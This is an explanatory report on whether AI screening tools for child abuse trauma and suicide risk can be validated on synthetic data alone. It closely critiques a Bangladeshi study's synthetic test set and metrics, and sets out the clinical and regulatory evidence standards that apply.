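# Validating safety-critical AI screening when only synthetic evaluation data exists

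## What is screening, what is synthetic data, and why might real cases be missing?

Screening sorts a population into people who need a closer look and people who do not, without diagnosing anyone. Schools screen for poor eyesight, and clinics screen for high blood pressure. Software can now do this sorting too. It turns questionnaire answers, free text, drawings or medical records into a score, and people who score above a cutoff go on to a professional. Some of these tools are meant to identify people in grave danger, such as abused children or people close to suicide.

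To find out whether such a tool works, a developer needs records of real people and a trustworthy verdict on each. In many places no such records exist, so some developers use invented cases, known as synthetic data. For example, Koli and Jely (2026), in *Explainable AI for Screening Abuse-Related Trauma in Bangladeshi Children*, tested their tool on 500 generated cases and no real children.

### Screening, diagnosis and prediction

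A diagnostic test should settle whether a person has a condition. A screening test is usually cheaper, quicker, safer and easier to get (Trevethan, 2017, *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*), but it makes more mistakes. Investigators can check a screening result immediately, but a prediction is about something that has not happened yet, such as whether a patient will harm herself in the next 90 days, so they have to wait to check it.

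Child protection doesn't fit this scheme well, because abuse is something done to a child, not a disease the child has. McTavish, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying children exposed to maltreatment*, therefore avoid the word "diagnosis". A checklist in an emergency department can only raise a suspicion. A clinician then weighs it and, where the law requires, reports it to the child protection agency, which investigates and confirms or rejects it. McTavish and colleagues also distinguish screening, in which staff ask the same questions of every child or every child in a high-risk group, from case-finding, in which clinicians watch for signs and follow them up child by child.

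When doctors miss a case of abuse, the child may go back to the abuser. *Analysis of missed cases of abusive head trauma*, a 1999 study, covered 173 abused children with head injuries. Doctors had already seen 54 of them after the abuse without recognising it. Fifteen of the 54 were injured again after the missed diagnosis, and earlier recognition might have prevented four of the five deaths in that group.

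False alarms put families who have done nothing wrong under suspicion. McTavish and colleagues modelled the use of SPUTOVAMO, a five-question checklist that Dutch emergency departments must use, on 100,000 injured children under eight, 2% of them physically abused. The checklist would identify all 2,000 abused children but also wrongly flag 13,230 others, any of whom could then go through a child protection investigation. The 100% detection rate is very uncertain, because it comes from a study with so few abused children that the confidence interval runs from 31% to 100%. Bailhache, Leroy and colleagues (2013) add in *Is early detection of abused children possible?* that a wrong accusation can stigmatise both parents and child.

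With suicide risk, a miss may leave someone without help shortly before a death. A false alarm often means only an extra conversation or a phone call, but it is more serious where it can lead to forced admission. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied a Pennsylvania county where chance largely decided which physician evaluated a patient, so similar patients saw physicians who were more or less inclined to hospitalise. Among patients whom some physicians would have admitted and others not, involuntary hospitalisation raised the probability of death by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, on a base of 1.1%. The result is preliminary, comes from one county and concerns doctors' judgement, not software, but it is a reason not to treat false alarms as harmless.

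### Counting the errors

Any measure of accuracy needs a reference standard, the best available way of deciding who truly has the condition. Researchers used to call this the "gold standard", but Trevethan notes that many have dropped the phrase because the standard can be wrong. The tool and the reference standard each classify every person as having the condition or not, which gives four possible combinations. The counts below are invented.

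| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool leaves unflagged, here 882 of 980, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 16 of 114, or 14%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have it, here 882 of 886, or 99.5%. Even a tool that flagged nobody would reach 98% on this last measure.

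People often confuse sensitivity with PPV. Sensitivity is the proportion of known cases that the screen flags, while PPV is the proportion of flagged people who are cases. Trevethan compares the confusion to reasoning that because dogs have four legs, an animal with four legs is probably a dog.

PPV also depends on how common the condition is. In symbols, with prevalence meaning the share of people who have the condition:

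PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If 200 of the 1,000 people were cases instead of 20, and the tool had the same sensitivity and specificity as in the table, it would flag 160 true cases and 80 others, and PPV would rise from 14% to 67%. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) did the same calculation in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* for a hypothetical algorithm that flags true cases at ten times the rate of non-cases, slightly better than the pooled results of the 53 studies they reviewed. Its PPV would be 0.1% for suicide in the general population, at a rate of 0.01% a year, 17% for suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm, at 2%, and 66% for repeated self-harm in that same group, at 16%. The PPV measured on a hand-assembled test set therefore depends heavily on the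 prevalence its builders chose.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a single cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. The table contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs, and the AUC is the proportion in which the case scores higher, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

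An algorithm can have a respectable AUC and still perform poorly at any usable cutoff. Spittal and colleagues pooled the studies that followed whole groups of patients and found AUCs of 0.69 for suicide and 0.80 for self-harm. At the cutoffs in use, those algorithms rated as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide, and PPV was only 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm. The reviewers concluded that the algorithms were too inaccurate for screening.

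Calibration, a separate property, is how closely the risks a tool assigns match the actual proportion of cases. If a tool gives 100 people a risk of 30%, about 30 of them should be cases. Halving every score would change the calibration but not the AUC, because people would still be ranked in the same order. Calibration matters most when a counsellor uses the number itself to decide how worried to be.

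### Four ways to invent a case

In *Synthetic Data*, Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022) found no widely accepted definition of synthetic data and proposed defining it as data that a purpose-built model or algorithm generates to solve a data science task. The generator is the procedure that produces the cases and usually their labels. Generators vary widely in how much they draw on data from real people.

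The simplest generator is a set of hand-written rules. Its author decides that a case is "traumatised", for example, looks up the average questionnaire score for traumatised children in the literature, and draws a score from a distribution around that average. Koli and Jely worked this way. The only real information comes from published summaries, such as averages, cutoffs and how often a sign appears in each group. The author mostly has to guess how the signs occur together within one child. Jordon and colleagues warn that data made without access to real data reflect the generator's settings and do not support reliable statistical conclusions about the world.

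A developer with real records can fit a statistical model to them and draw artificial records from it. The real records describe individuals, including combinations of traits that published averages would not show, and the synthetic labels follow the pattern of the recorded ones. Errors and gaps in the real records carry over too. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025), in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, give the example of 1,000 synthetic patients made from ten Native American individuals. The synthetic file is a hundred times larger but contains no more information than the original ten records. The method also needs labelled records, so a developer who has none can use it only with records from another population.

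A third route is to have a language model write a case, such as a diary entry or a message to a helpline, or act as a simulated patient and answer the tool's questions in conversation. Real information gets in through the model's training text and through the tester's instructions, which may be one line or a detailed profile based on a clinical file. It is hard to trace a particular detail back to a particular person. The label normally comes from the instructions too. If the tester told the model to play someone who is suicidal, the conversation counts as a suicidal case, even if it is unconvincing.

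Finally, clinicians can write the cases themselves, usually as short descriptions called vignettes. These fall outside the definition above because no algorithm makes them, but they serve the same purpose in a test. Clinicians draw on their training and their memory of real patients. That memory includes children whom someone brought to a clinic but not those whom nobody noticed, which is a problem when testing a screening tool.

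Whoever makes a case using rules, a language model or a vignette also decides the right answer. The answers come from judgements about real people only when a fitted model generates the cases.

### Why the real labels are missing

Most abused children do not tell anyone who could record the abuse. Pereira, Peterman and colleagues (2020), in *Disclosure, reporting and help seeking among child survivors of violence*, used national surveys of 13- to 17-year-olds in six countries. Among those who had suffered physical or sexual violence, the share who had told a relative, friend or other informal contact ranged from 23% in Cambodia to 54% in Malawi. The share who had told a formal service or sought help from one ranged from 0.1% in Cambodia to 25% in Tanzania, where the question covered only sexual violence. The surveys differed in wording, so the countries are only roughly comparable. Children's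 reasons for silence included self-blame, not seeing the violence as a problem and not wanting services. At the Cambodian rate, the files of clinics, police and social workers would include about one in every thousand abused children.

*Disclosing Child Sexual Abuse to a Health Professional* cites an estimate that 20% of female survivors and 39% of male survivors never disclose the abuse. *Adult and Adolescent Disclosures of Child Sexual Abuse* describes disclosure as the main way sexual abuse comes to light, since physical evidence is often lacking. *Forensic Perspectives on Child Sexual Abuse Disclosure in Greece* found physical injuries in 23.6% of 89 cases that reached a forensic physician, and an average delay of 79 days before disclosure.

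So real records not only have few "yes" labels, but their "no" labels may also be wrong. A child recorded as not abused may have been abused and told no one, and a tool that correctly flags her would be marked as raising a false alarm.

Real cases may also be missing because the outcome is rare, especially when it is suicide. At a rate of 0.01% a year, a researcher would have to follow a million people for a year to observe about 100 deaths. Some countries can do this. The studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled covered 35 million records and 249,000 episodes of suicide or self-harm, and most of the data came from health systems and national registers that already held it. But 30 of the 53 studies came from the United States and none came from Africa, Latin America or the Indian subcontinent, so whether real labels exist depends heavily on where the tool will be used.

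Even when records exist, the law often restricts who may see them. Koul and colleagues name strict regulation as one reason developers are short of health data. Emanuel and colleagues describe how US privacy laws and disconnected databases make it hard to follow one person through hospital, legal and autopsy records. Their own study was possible because Allegheny County had unusually well-integrated data. For Koli and Jely, collecting new records would have meant asking abused children for their stories and drawings, which they thought impossible to justify for an unproven prototype.

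Someone also has to label the real cases. No definitive test for abuse exists, so researchers rely on court decisions, findings by child protection agencies or expert opinion. Bailhache and colleagues found that nobody had established how accurate any of these are. Expert opinion also requires specialists, who can be scarce. One French study of head injuries in small children used a panel of a forensic neurosurgeon, a paediatrician, a psychologist and a social worker. Bangladesh has six child psychiatrists, according to World Health Organization figures cited by Koli and Jely.

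Even well-resourced studies can leave most children unchecked against the reference standard. In a study of Escape, another emergency-department checklist, researchers applied the standard to only 55 of 18,275 children, according to McTavish and colleagues. Their review rated all but one of its 31 studies at high risk of bias. If investigators look mainly at the children whom the checklist flagged, they cannot know how many cases it missed. *Screening tools used by paediatric healthcare providers to identify child maltreatment*, a 2025 review, included eight studies that reported neither sensitivity nor specificity. Much of the existing evidence on abuse screening in real children is therefore weak, so developers who test on synthetic cases are not ignoring a large body of good evidence.

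### Training on invented cases and testing on them

Developers use synthetic data both to train a tool and to test it, and these uses are easily confused. Training adjusts the tool's algorithm until its output fits the synthetic cases. Testing uses synthetic cases to measure how well the finished tool performs. Much of the medical debate, including the warnings of Koul and colleagues, concerns training.

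Training a screening tool on synthetic cases is risky because the invented patients may be unrealistic. If they are, the tool will do badly on real patients, but a test on real people will reveal this before anyone relies on the tool. This process could produce plenty of useful software, and Jordon and colleagues recommend synthetic data for speeding up development, provided developers evaluate the final tool on real data.

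Testing on synthetic cases removes that check. Suppose someone building a generator believes that abused children are withdrawn, and so makes every abused child in the test set withdrawn. A tool that looks for withdrawn children will score very well. It will miss the abused child who is loud and cheerful at school, but the results won't show this because the test set contains no such child.

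## What does a screening study built only on synthetic data show?

Koli and Jely designed ShishuRaksha AI to help school counsellors, charity field workers and child welfare officers in Bangladesh decide which children to refer to the country's few specialists. They claim only that the design is feasible, and they warn that a system with their score on synthetic data "could sit near chance" on real children. Most of the problems below come from their own list of limitations, but the list omits a few that affect how to read the main result.

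### How the tool would work

The design has four channels, each with a fixed weight. The questionnaire channel combines the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire (SDQ), a short general measure of children's emotional and behavioural problems, with the Child PTSD Symptom Scale (CPSS), on which children report trauma symptoms themselves. The text channel takes a free-text account in Bengali. For the drawing channel, the child draws a house, a tree and a person (the House-Tree-Person test), and the software looks for supposed signs of distress such as omitted figures, dark shading or heavy line pressure. The last channel analyses facial expressions during an interview.

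The test used much thinner inputs than the design calls for.

| Channel | Weight | Planned input | Input in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.40 | SDQ and CPSS answers | Scores drawn from assumed distributions |
| Text | 0.25 | A written account, encoded by the language model BanglaBERT | Five text features, three of them made from the label |
| Drawing | 0.20 | A picture, plus 20 yes/no markers | The 20 markers and an overall marker score, with no pictures |
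| Face | 0.15 | Facial expression | Nothing |

To combine the channels, the software turns each one into a list of numbers and multiplies it by a fixed random matrix to get a list of 128 numbers. It then blends the four lists according to their similarity, a step called attention, and joins the results into one list of 512 numbers. None of this is trained on cases. Koli and Jely accept that this may make the software much less accurate, but argue that it lets a psychologist read the weights, disagree with them and change them. That is true of the four channel weights, but a psychologist could probably do little with a random matrix. Koli and Jely also give no formula for turning the 512 numbers into one risk score.

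The score runs from 0 to 1. The tool refers children who score at least 0.25 to a school counsellor, those who score at least 0.50 to the national child helpline within 24 hours, and those who score at least 0.75 to a One-Stop Crisis Centre immediately. The user gets a report in Bangla and English that lists how much each channel raised or lowered the score. In one worked example, a synthetic 12-year-old scored 0.618, and the CPSS total contributed most to that score. Koli and Jely point out that such an explanation reflects the design's assumptions as much as the evidence about the child.

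An override rule puts the child in at least the helpline tier if any single channel scores above 0.85, whatever the combined score. The stated reason is that "a frightening drawing should not be averaged away by a calm questionnaire." The paper calls the 0.85 trigger an open clinical question and reports no results for the rule. The rule can only add flags, so it will catch some extra cases and raise some extra false alarms. It also cancels the drawing channel's low weight when the drawing looks most alarming, which is awkward given the evidence on drawings discussed below.

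### Five hundred generated children

The generator follows hand-written rules. It first labels about 20% of the children positive, then samples questionnaire scores that fit the label and the published cutoffs. It sets each drawing marker to present or absent at a rate taken from the House-Tree-Person literature. The Bengali accounts come from templates, some with trauma content and some without.

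Koli and Jely knew that clean data of this kind would be too easy, so they damaged it in four ways:

- Questionnaire scores get up to 15% measurement error either way, 10% of reporters misclassify the child, and 5% of subscales go missing.
- The software misreads 20% of the drawing markers, and the overall marker score shifts by up to 0.1.
- 15% of trauma accounts turn into non-trauma accounts, to imitate children who disclose only in part, and 10% turn the other way.
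- 8% of the labels flip, to imitate disagreement between raters.

The result was 500 cases, 116 of them positive (23.2%).

The noise makes the two groups harder to tell apart, but it doesn't remove the assumed difference between them. A real child who hides abuse probably hides it in both the questionnaire and the written account. In the generator as described, misleading questionnaires and misleading accounts occur independently, which helps any tool that combines the two. According to the paper, nobody can test whether the four kinds of noise resemble real conditions until real data exist.

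### The tested models were stand-ins

All the results come from large collections of decision trees trained on the same kinds of features that the engine described above uses, not from the engine itself. Koli and Jely explain that they tested these models because the engine produces a fixed score rather than a fitted probability. They list this substitution as a limitation and say that the gap between the engine and the models is unknown.

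Their reason would justify leaving out a calibration test, but not the AUC, which needs only a ranking, and a fixed score provides one. The substitution matters because the tree models could learn the generator's rules from labelled examples, while the engine could not because it isn't trained.

The study used five-fold cross-validation to avoid testing a model on cases it had trained on. It split the 500 cases into five parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other four. It had no separate test set, on the grounds that with only 500 cases, holding one out would add more noise than rigour. That would be a reasonable trade with real children, but here the generator could have produced another 5,000 cases from a new random seed with almost no effort.

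A bigger test set would still have come from the same rules. The confidence intervals come from resampling the 500 generated cases 1,000 times, so they indicate how much the score might change with a different batch of generated children. A developer could make them as narrow as desired by generating more cases, without learning anything about real children.

### Where the 0.874 comes from

The main result is an AUC of 0.874 for the model that combines three channels, compared with 0.756 for the SDQ alone. The combined model therefore ranks a random positive case above a random negative one 87.4% of the time.

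Koli and Jely also removed one channel at a time. The scores without an interval follow from the drops they report.

| Channels in the model | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SDQ only | 0.756 | 0.705–0.803 |
| Text only | 0.768 | 0.716–0.815 |
| Drawing only | 0.774 | 0.718–0.827 |
| Questionnaires and drawing | 0.775 | |
| Text and drawing | 0.822 | |
| Questionnaires and text | 0.844 | |
| All three | 0.874 | 0.834–0.908 |

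Without the text channel, questionnaires and drawings together reach 0.775, practically the same as drawings alone, so nearly all the benefit of combining channels depends on the text. The single-channel drawing model used a different kind of tree ensemble, so small differences between the two results mean little.

The text channel also has the most serious flaw. Three of its five features (emotional density, trauma keywords and a disclosure score) were made by adding noise to the label, not extracted from the generated accounts, so a model that uses them is partly being given the label. Koli and Jely disclose this plainly and tell readers to discount the text result. But the same discount has to apply to the 0.874. Without the text, the comparison is 0.775 against 0.756, a difference well within the margin of error.

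The comparison with the SDQ is also uneven, because the questionnaire channel includes the CPSS, a measure made specifically for trauma, while the baseline uses only the SDQ, a general questionnaire. To judge whether the drawings and software are worth the trouble, a counsellor would need a baseline with both questionnaires, which the authors don't report.

They checked whether their choice of weights mattered. The AUC stayed between 0.865 and 0.875 with equal weights, with the questionnaire and text weights swapped, with a heavier weight on drawings, and with the weighted score removed. This is as expected, because tree models learn how much to rely on each feature. So the test doesn't show whether 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 are good weights for the engine.

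### From the test set to a school

At the lowest referral threshold, 0.25, the combined model had a sensitivity of 0.707 and a specificity of 0.878. It flagged 82 of the 116 positive cases and 47 of the 384 negative ones, for a PPV of 0.64. At 0.50, sensitivity fell to 0.603 and specificity rose to 0.930. At 0.75, the cutoff for immediate referral to a crisis centre, specificity was 0.956, but sensitivity was 0.457, so the model missed more than half the positive cases. These thresholds apply to the tree models' probabilities. The engine's scores use a different scale, so a threshold of 0.25 on those scores could give quite different error rates.

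That PPV reflects the 23.2% prevalence produced by the generator's settings. The table shows results for 1,000 children, with sensitivity fixed at 0.707, specificity fixed at 0.878, and only the prevalence changing. Koli and Jely report only the first PPV, and the others follow from the standard formula.

| Children with the condition | Cases flagged | Cases missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
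| 23.2% (test set) | 164 | 68 | 94 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 35 | 15 | 116 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 14 | 6 | 120 | 0.11 |

At 2%, about nine of every ten flagged children would not have the condition, and each of them would take up a counsellor's time.

It isn't clear which row is closest to a Bangladeshi school, and the answer depends on what counts as a case. Sidders, Dorna and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Detection of Child Maltreatment and Neglect*, estimated from psychological assessments that 35% of pupils at five Argentine primary schools had suffered some maltreatment or neglect, and that 11% were in urgent situations with a potential risk of death or serious harm. If the tool's users counted every form of maltreatment, PPV could be as good as in the test set or better. But ShishuRaksha AI screens more narrowly for psychological trauma from abuse, and a developer who doesn't know how common that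 is can't promise any particular PPV.

### Overconfidence and the urban gap

The combined model was reasonably well calibrated overall. Across ten bands of predicted risk, the average gap between the predicted risk and the actual share of positives was 0.074. Calibration was worst at the highest predicted risks, where the model predicted about 0.85 to 0.97 and the actual share was about 0.65 to 0.83, so the scores a counsellor would take most seriously overstate the risk. Koli and Jely conclude that nobody should read the raw scores as probabilities.

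The flipped labels may explain part of this overconfidence. If the generator flips 8% of labels at random, only about 92% of labels will be positive even in a group made up entirely of traumatised children, so a prediction of 0.97 is too high for any group. With real children, the pattern of overconfidence could be different or absent.

The paper also compares subgroups. AUCs for age and gender groups stayed within about 0.05 of the overall AUC. The AUC was 0.780 (interval 0.648 to 0.885) for the 119 cases placed in the Dhaka and Chittagong divisions, which the paper treats as urban, and 0.902 (interval 0.863 to 0.938) for cases from all other divisions. The paper calls this gap suggestive because the intervals overlap, and makes it a priority for any study of real children.

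That probably reads too much into the gap for urban cases. No urban children took part, and the authors describe no rule that makes the generator treat urban cases differently. Judging from the widths of the intervals, chance alone would produce a gap this large in roughly one comparison in twenty, and the authors made several comparisons. If an undocumented rule did cause the gap, it would only reflect how the generator was coded. Either way, the gap is not evidence that the tool would work worse in Dhaka. The similar scores for boys and girls likewise give no reason to think it would treat them equally.

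### A score above the ceiling

The flipped labels raise a more basic problem, which Koli and Jely do not mention. If some labels are wrong at random, even a perfect tool will seem to make mistakes, because it can't guess which labels the generator flipped. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, worked out how much this lowers the AUC. Let α be the share of positive labels that are wrong and β the share of negative labels that are wrong. Then

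measured AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β) / 2

where the true AUC is the one the tool would get with correct labels. The formula assumes that the tool's inputs depend on the child's true state and not on the flip.

Neither paper applies this to the Bangladeshi test set, but the published settings are enough to do so. Of the 500 children, 100 (20%) are traumatised and 400 are not. Flipping 8% of the labels in each group gives 8 traumatised children a negative label and 32 others a positive one. Of the 124 positive labels (92 + 32), 32 are now wrong, so α = 0.258. Of the 376 negative labels, 8 are wrong, so β = 0.021. A perfect tool, with a true AUC of 1, would therefore have a measured AUC of 0.721 + 0.140, or about 0.86.

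The combined model scored 0.874. On this calculation it did slightly better than a tool that never makes a mistake.

Luck could explain some of this. The ceiling of 0.86 is an average, and it varies by about 0.02 either way in a set with 116 positive labels, so this set may have had a ceiling of 0.88 or 0.90. But the model would still have to be almost perfect. Even the bottom of its confidence interval, 0.834, converts to a true AUC of 0.96, and its sensitivity at the lowest threshold would rise from 0.707 to about 0.92. Such accuracy is hard to believe when the model works from questionnaires full of errors, drawings with a fifth of the markers misread, and accounts that are often misleading.

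The flips may also have leaked into the inputs. Koli and Jely made three text features from the label but don't say whether they used it before or after flipping. If they used it after, the features contain information about the flips, and the model can beat the ceiling in a way no tool could with real children. This would also fit the large drop when they removed the text. With questionnaires and drawings alone, the model's AUC was 0.775, which is well below the ceiling and converts to a true AUC of about 0.88.

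Alternatively, the generator may have flipped the labels first and then made every feature from the flipped label. The flips would then add no noise and would only raise the expected share of positives from 20% to about 25%. The ceiling would return to 1, and 0.874 would not be surprising. But the test set would have three kinds of noise instead of four, making it easier than its description suggests. The released code would show which step came first.

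### The drawings

The drawing channel is the clearest case of a generator producing a result its author put in. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether children's drawings reveal abuse, and reviews of the research are mostly negative. *Projective Techniques and the Detection of Child Sexual Abuse* (Garb, Wood and Nezworski, 2000) argued that nobody should use drawings or similar tests for this purpose because many of the supporting studies were flawed. *Can Projective Drawings Detect if a Child Experienced Sexual or Physical Abuse?* (Allen and Tussey, 2012) reviewed the controlled studies and found no single marker or scoring system with enough evidence behind it. Individual studies had reported positive results, but other researchers rarely replicated them, and other factors, such as mental illness, could often explain them.

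The evidence on mental illness in general is more divided. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The House-Tree-Person test is not valid for the prediction of mental health*, collected drawings and depression scores from 4,196 Chinese children and adolescents. They trained neural networks on the whole pictures, in case people had overlooked something in them. The networks learned to recognise houses, trees and persons but could not distinguish the drawings of depressed children from the others.

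On the other side, *Analysis of the screening and predicting characteristics of the house-tree-person drawing test* (Guo, Feng and colleagues, 2023) pooled earlier studies and found that 39 of 50 drawing characteristics were associated with mental disorders. *Feature analysis of depression patients' house-tree-person drawings using convolutional neural networks* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.96 for depression, and 1.00 for telling moderate from severe depression. A perfect score on such a fine distinction is a reason to check closely how the researchers collected and divided the drawings. A child can also be depressed without having been abused, so even a reliable test for depression would not answer the harder question of whether a child has been abused.

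Koli and Jely cite both Allen and Tussey's review and the 4,196-child study, and say this evidence led them to give drawings a low weight and use them only to set priorities. That is sensible for the tool's design, but they didn't apply the same evidence to the generator. It sets the drawing markers at different rates for traumatised and other children, using figures from the literature that the reviewers found unreliable. If they had followed the reviews and used the same rates for both groups, drawings alone would have scored about 0.5. Drawings scored 0.774, the highest of the three single channels. The low weight couldn't correct for this because the tree models set their own weights. Koli and Jely's claim that the drawing channel adds "plausibly real signal" goes further than their data allow.

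Drawings did much worse with real children. Sidders and colleagues gave Argentine pupils two other drawing tasks, a person in the rain and the child's family doing something together. Psychologists flagged a child only if both drawings looked high-risk, a deliberately cautious rule that is the opposite of ShishuRaksha AI's override. The psychologists' ratings agreed well with their supervisors' (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the drawings could be scored consistently. Checked against full psychological assessments, however, the drawings had a specificity of 87% and a sensitivity of only 25.5%.

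The study also used a self-concept questionnaire for older pupils and a checklist for teachers. When a flag from any of the three tools counted, sensitivity rose to 37% and specificity fell to 81%. The combined model in the synthetic test had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 88%. The tools, the country and the definition of a case all differ, and the Argentine figures are uncertain because the psychologists assessed only 57 of the roughly 800 children whom no tool had flagged. Those figures may overstate the drawings' accuracy. The full assessment also included a House-Tree-Person test, so a child whose drawings had raised concern at screening was more likely to be judged a case.

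## What evidence do clinical standards and regulators ask for?

Medical researchers usually test a screening tool in stages, starting with checks on the software and ending with studies of whether the tool leaves people better off. Regulators and journals draw on the same sequence, though they name and divide the stages differently. Koli and Jely used the statistics of the second stage, but they couldn't complete that stage without real children.

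### The usual sequence

Analytic testing comes first and checks that the software does what its designers intended. Testers use inputs with known correct outputs to confirm that questionnaire totals add up, that a missing answer doesn't crash the program, and that the same answers always give the same score. Invented cases work well for this, but software can pass these tests even if its score has nothing to do with abuse.

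A retrospective accuracy study runs the tool on records of real people whose true status is already known from a reference standard. It gives the first real estimates of the tool's sensitivity and specificity, provided the people in the records resemble those the tool will screen.

A tool's good results at one hospital may depend on something specific to that hospital, such as how its staff word their notes. External validation therefore tests the finished tool on people from elsewhere. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals across the United States were already using it when outside researchers found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

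Stored records can't show how people will behave when a screening tool is in use. A busy counsellor may ignore the score or trust it too much, and a child may answer differently when the questions come from a tablet. Evaluators look for these problems in small-scale early live use, often after a silent trial in which the people handling the cases don't see the output.

Finally, researchers compare outcomes such as repeat injuries or suicide attempts between people who were screened and people who were not, ideally after assigning them at random. An accurate tool that staff use properly can still fail to improve these outcomes if the help that follows a flag doesn't work.

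### Who belongs in the test set

The results of an accuracy study depend heavily on how researchers choose the participants. *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets* (Chalkidou, Shokraneh et al., 2022) sets out 15 principles, developed after a literature review and discussions with the AI group of the UK National Screening Committee. The paper covers images such as mammograms, but most of its principles apply equally to questionnaires and text.

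The test set should come from several centres and not overlap with the development data. Researchers should include people consecutively or at random from those who attend screening. If the condition is so rare that this would yield only a few cases, they can include every case and a random sample of everyone else. They should limit how many versions of a tool they test on the same data, because picking the best of many versions inflates the measured performance.

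Chalkidou and colleagues recommend reporting PPV at the prevalence in the actual screening programme. They consider the AUC less useful in screening, where staff make a yes-or-no decision at one cutoff. Koli and Jely's main result is an AUC, and they give PPVs only at the generator's prevalence.

The principles also warn against building a test set from a group of obvious cases and a separate group of healthy people. This produces spectrum bias, an error that arises when a test set leaves out part of the range of people the tool will screen. Mild cases are harder to catch than severe ones, and people with some other problem are easier to flag by mistake than healthy people. A test set without mild cases or people with other problems therefore makes the tool look better than it is.

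Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992) measured the effect in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, a study of 366 adults who had a quick dipstick test for urinary infection. The same test detected 92% of infections among patients whose symptoms had already made doctors think an infection likely, but only 56% among the other patients.

An invented example shows how this could affect a school screening tool. Suppose the tool flags 95% of severely traumatised children and 50% of mildly traumatised ones. It also flags 5% of children who are doing well and 30% of children who are distressed for another reason, such as a death in the family. The middle column below describes a test on only severely traumatised children and children who are doing well. In the school, 30% of the traumatised children are severe cases and 20% of the other children are distressed for another reason.

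| | Severe cases against untroubled children | All children in the school |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 64% |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% |
| PPV if 2% are cases | 28% | 11% |

So it isn't enough to correct a test result for prevalence, as the earlier tables for ShishuRaksha AI do. Those tables hold sensitivity and specificity fixed, but both may change when the tool moves from a test set to a school.

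A rule-based generator can easily build spectrum bias into a test set. If its average scores come from studies that compared children in treatment with healthy children, the two generated groups will differ just as clearly. Koli and Jely describe only two kinds of child, traumatised and not traumatised. Their random noise doesn't add bereaved or bullied children, whose answers would consistently resemble those of an abused child.

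### Finding more cases is not the same as helping

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises American clinicians, looks for evidence that screening improves health. It recommends screening adults and adolescents for depression. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to weigh the benefits of screening for suicide risk against the harms, in 2022 for children and adolescents and in 2023 for adults. This conclusion leaves open whether screening works, and it doesn't tell clinicians to ignore a patient who seems suicidal.

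In 2024 the Task Force also found insufficient evidence on what primary care clinicians can do to prevent the maltreatment of children who show no signs of it. This finding concerns preventive help, such as home visits and referrals to family services, not the accuracy of screening tools. But if nobody knows whether the help offered to flagged families works, a more sensitive tool won't necessarily protect more children.

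More detection could even do harm if it leads to more forced admissions like those Emanuel and colleagues studied. In Bangladesh, where specialists are few, a tool that flags thousands of children could also delay care for those who need it most urgently.

### Reporting checklists don't certify a tool

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) is one of the newest of several checklists for studies of medical AI. More than 240 people took part in the consultation. The guideline adds 18 new or modified items to a 2015 checklist for accuracy studies, and encourages researchers to describe how they handled their datasets, evaluated the tool and addressed bias and fairness. DECIDE-AI and TRIPOD-LLM are reporting checklists for other kinds of study, while PROBAST+AI helps readers judge a finished study.

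| Checklist | Kind of study | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | Accuracy of a diagnostic AI tool | Authors report the data, the tool, the reference standard and the errors |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early live use of AI that supports clinical decisions | Authors report how staff used the tool, and any malfunctions or harm |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Language models in health care | Authors report the model version, the instructions it received and how they judged its output |
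| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Prediction models of any kind | Reviewers judge the risk of bias and whether the results apply to the intended patients |

A study can satisfy every item of a reporting checklist even if its tool is useless or its test is weak. These checklists are meant to elicit details like Koli and Jely's disclosure about their text features, but the disclosure doesn't make their test any stronger.

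PROBAST+AI goes further because it requires reviewers to reach a verdict. Among other things, they assess whether a study's participants match the people the model will be used on. A study with no participants is unlikely to do well on that criterion.

### The FDA

In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The FDA asks anyone who submits synthetic data to explain fully how they made it and why it suits the purpose. The draft neither bans synthetic test data nor accepts it in general.

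Its other recommendations would be hard to meet without real patients. The test data should represent the people the device is intended for, and should generally come from different clinical sites than the development data. The reference standard should be a way of establishing a patient's true condition that current medical practice supports. If clinicians supply the labels, the company should state how many took part, their qualifications and how often they disagreed. Labels from a generator don't come from a clinician or a patient, so the company would have no such details to report.

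The draft isn't binding. In October 2026, the FDA planned to finalise it within 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

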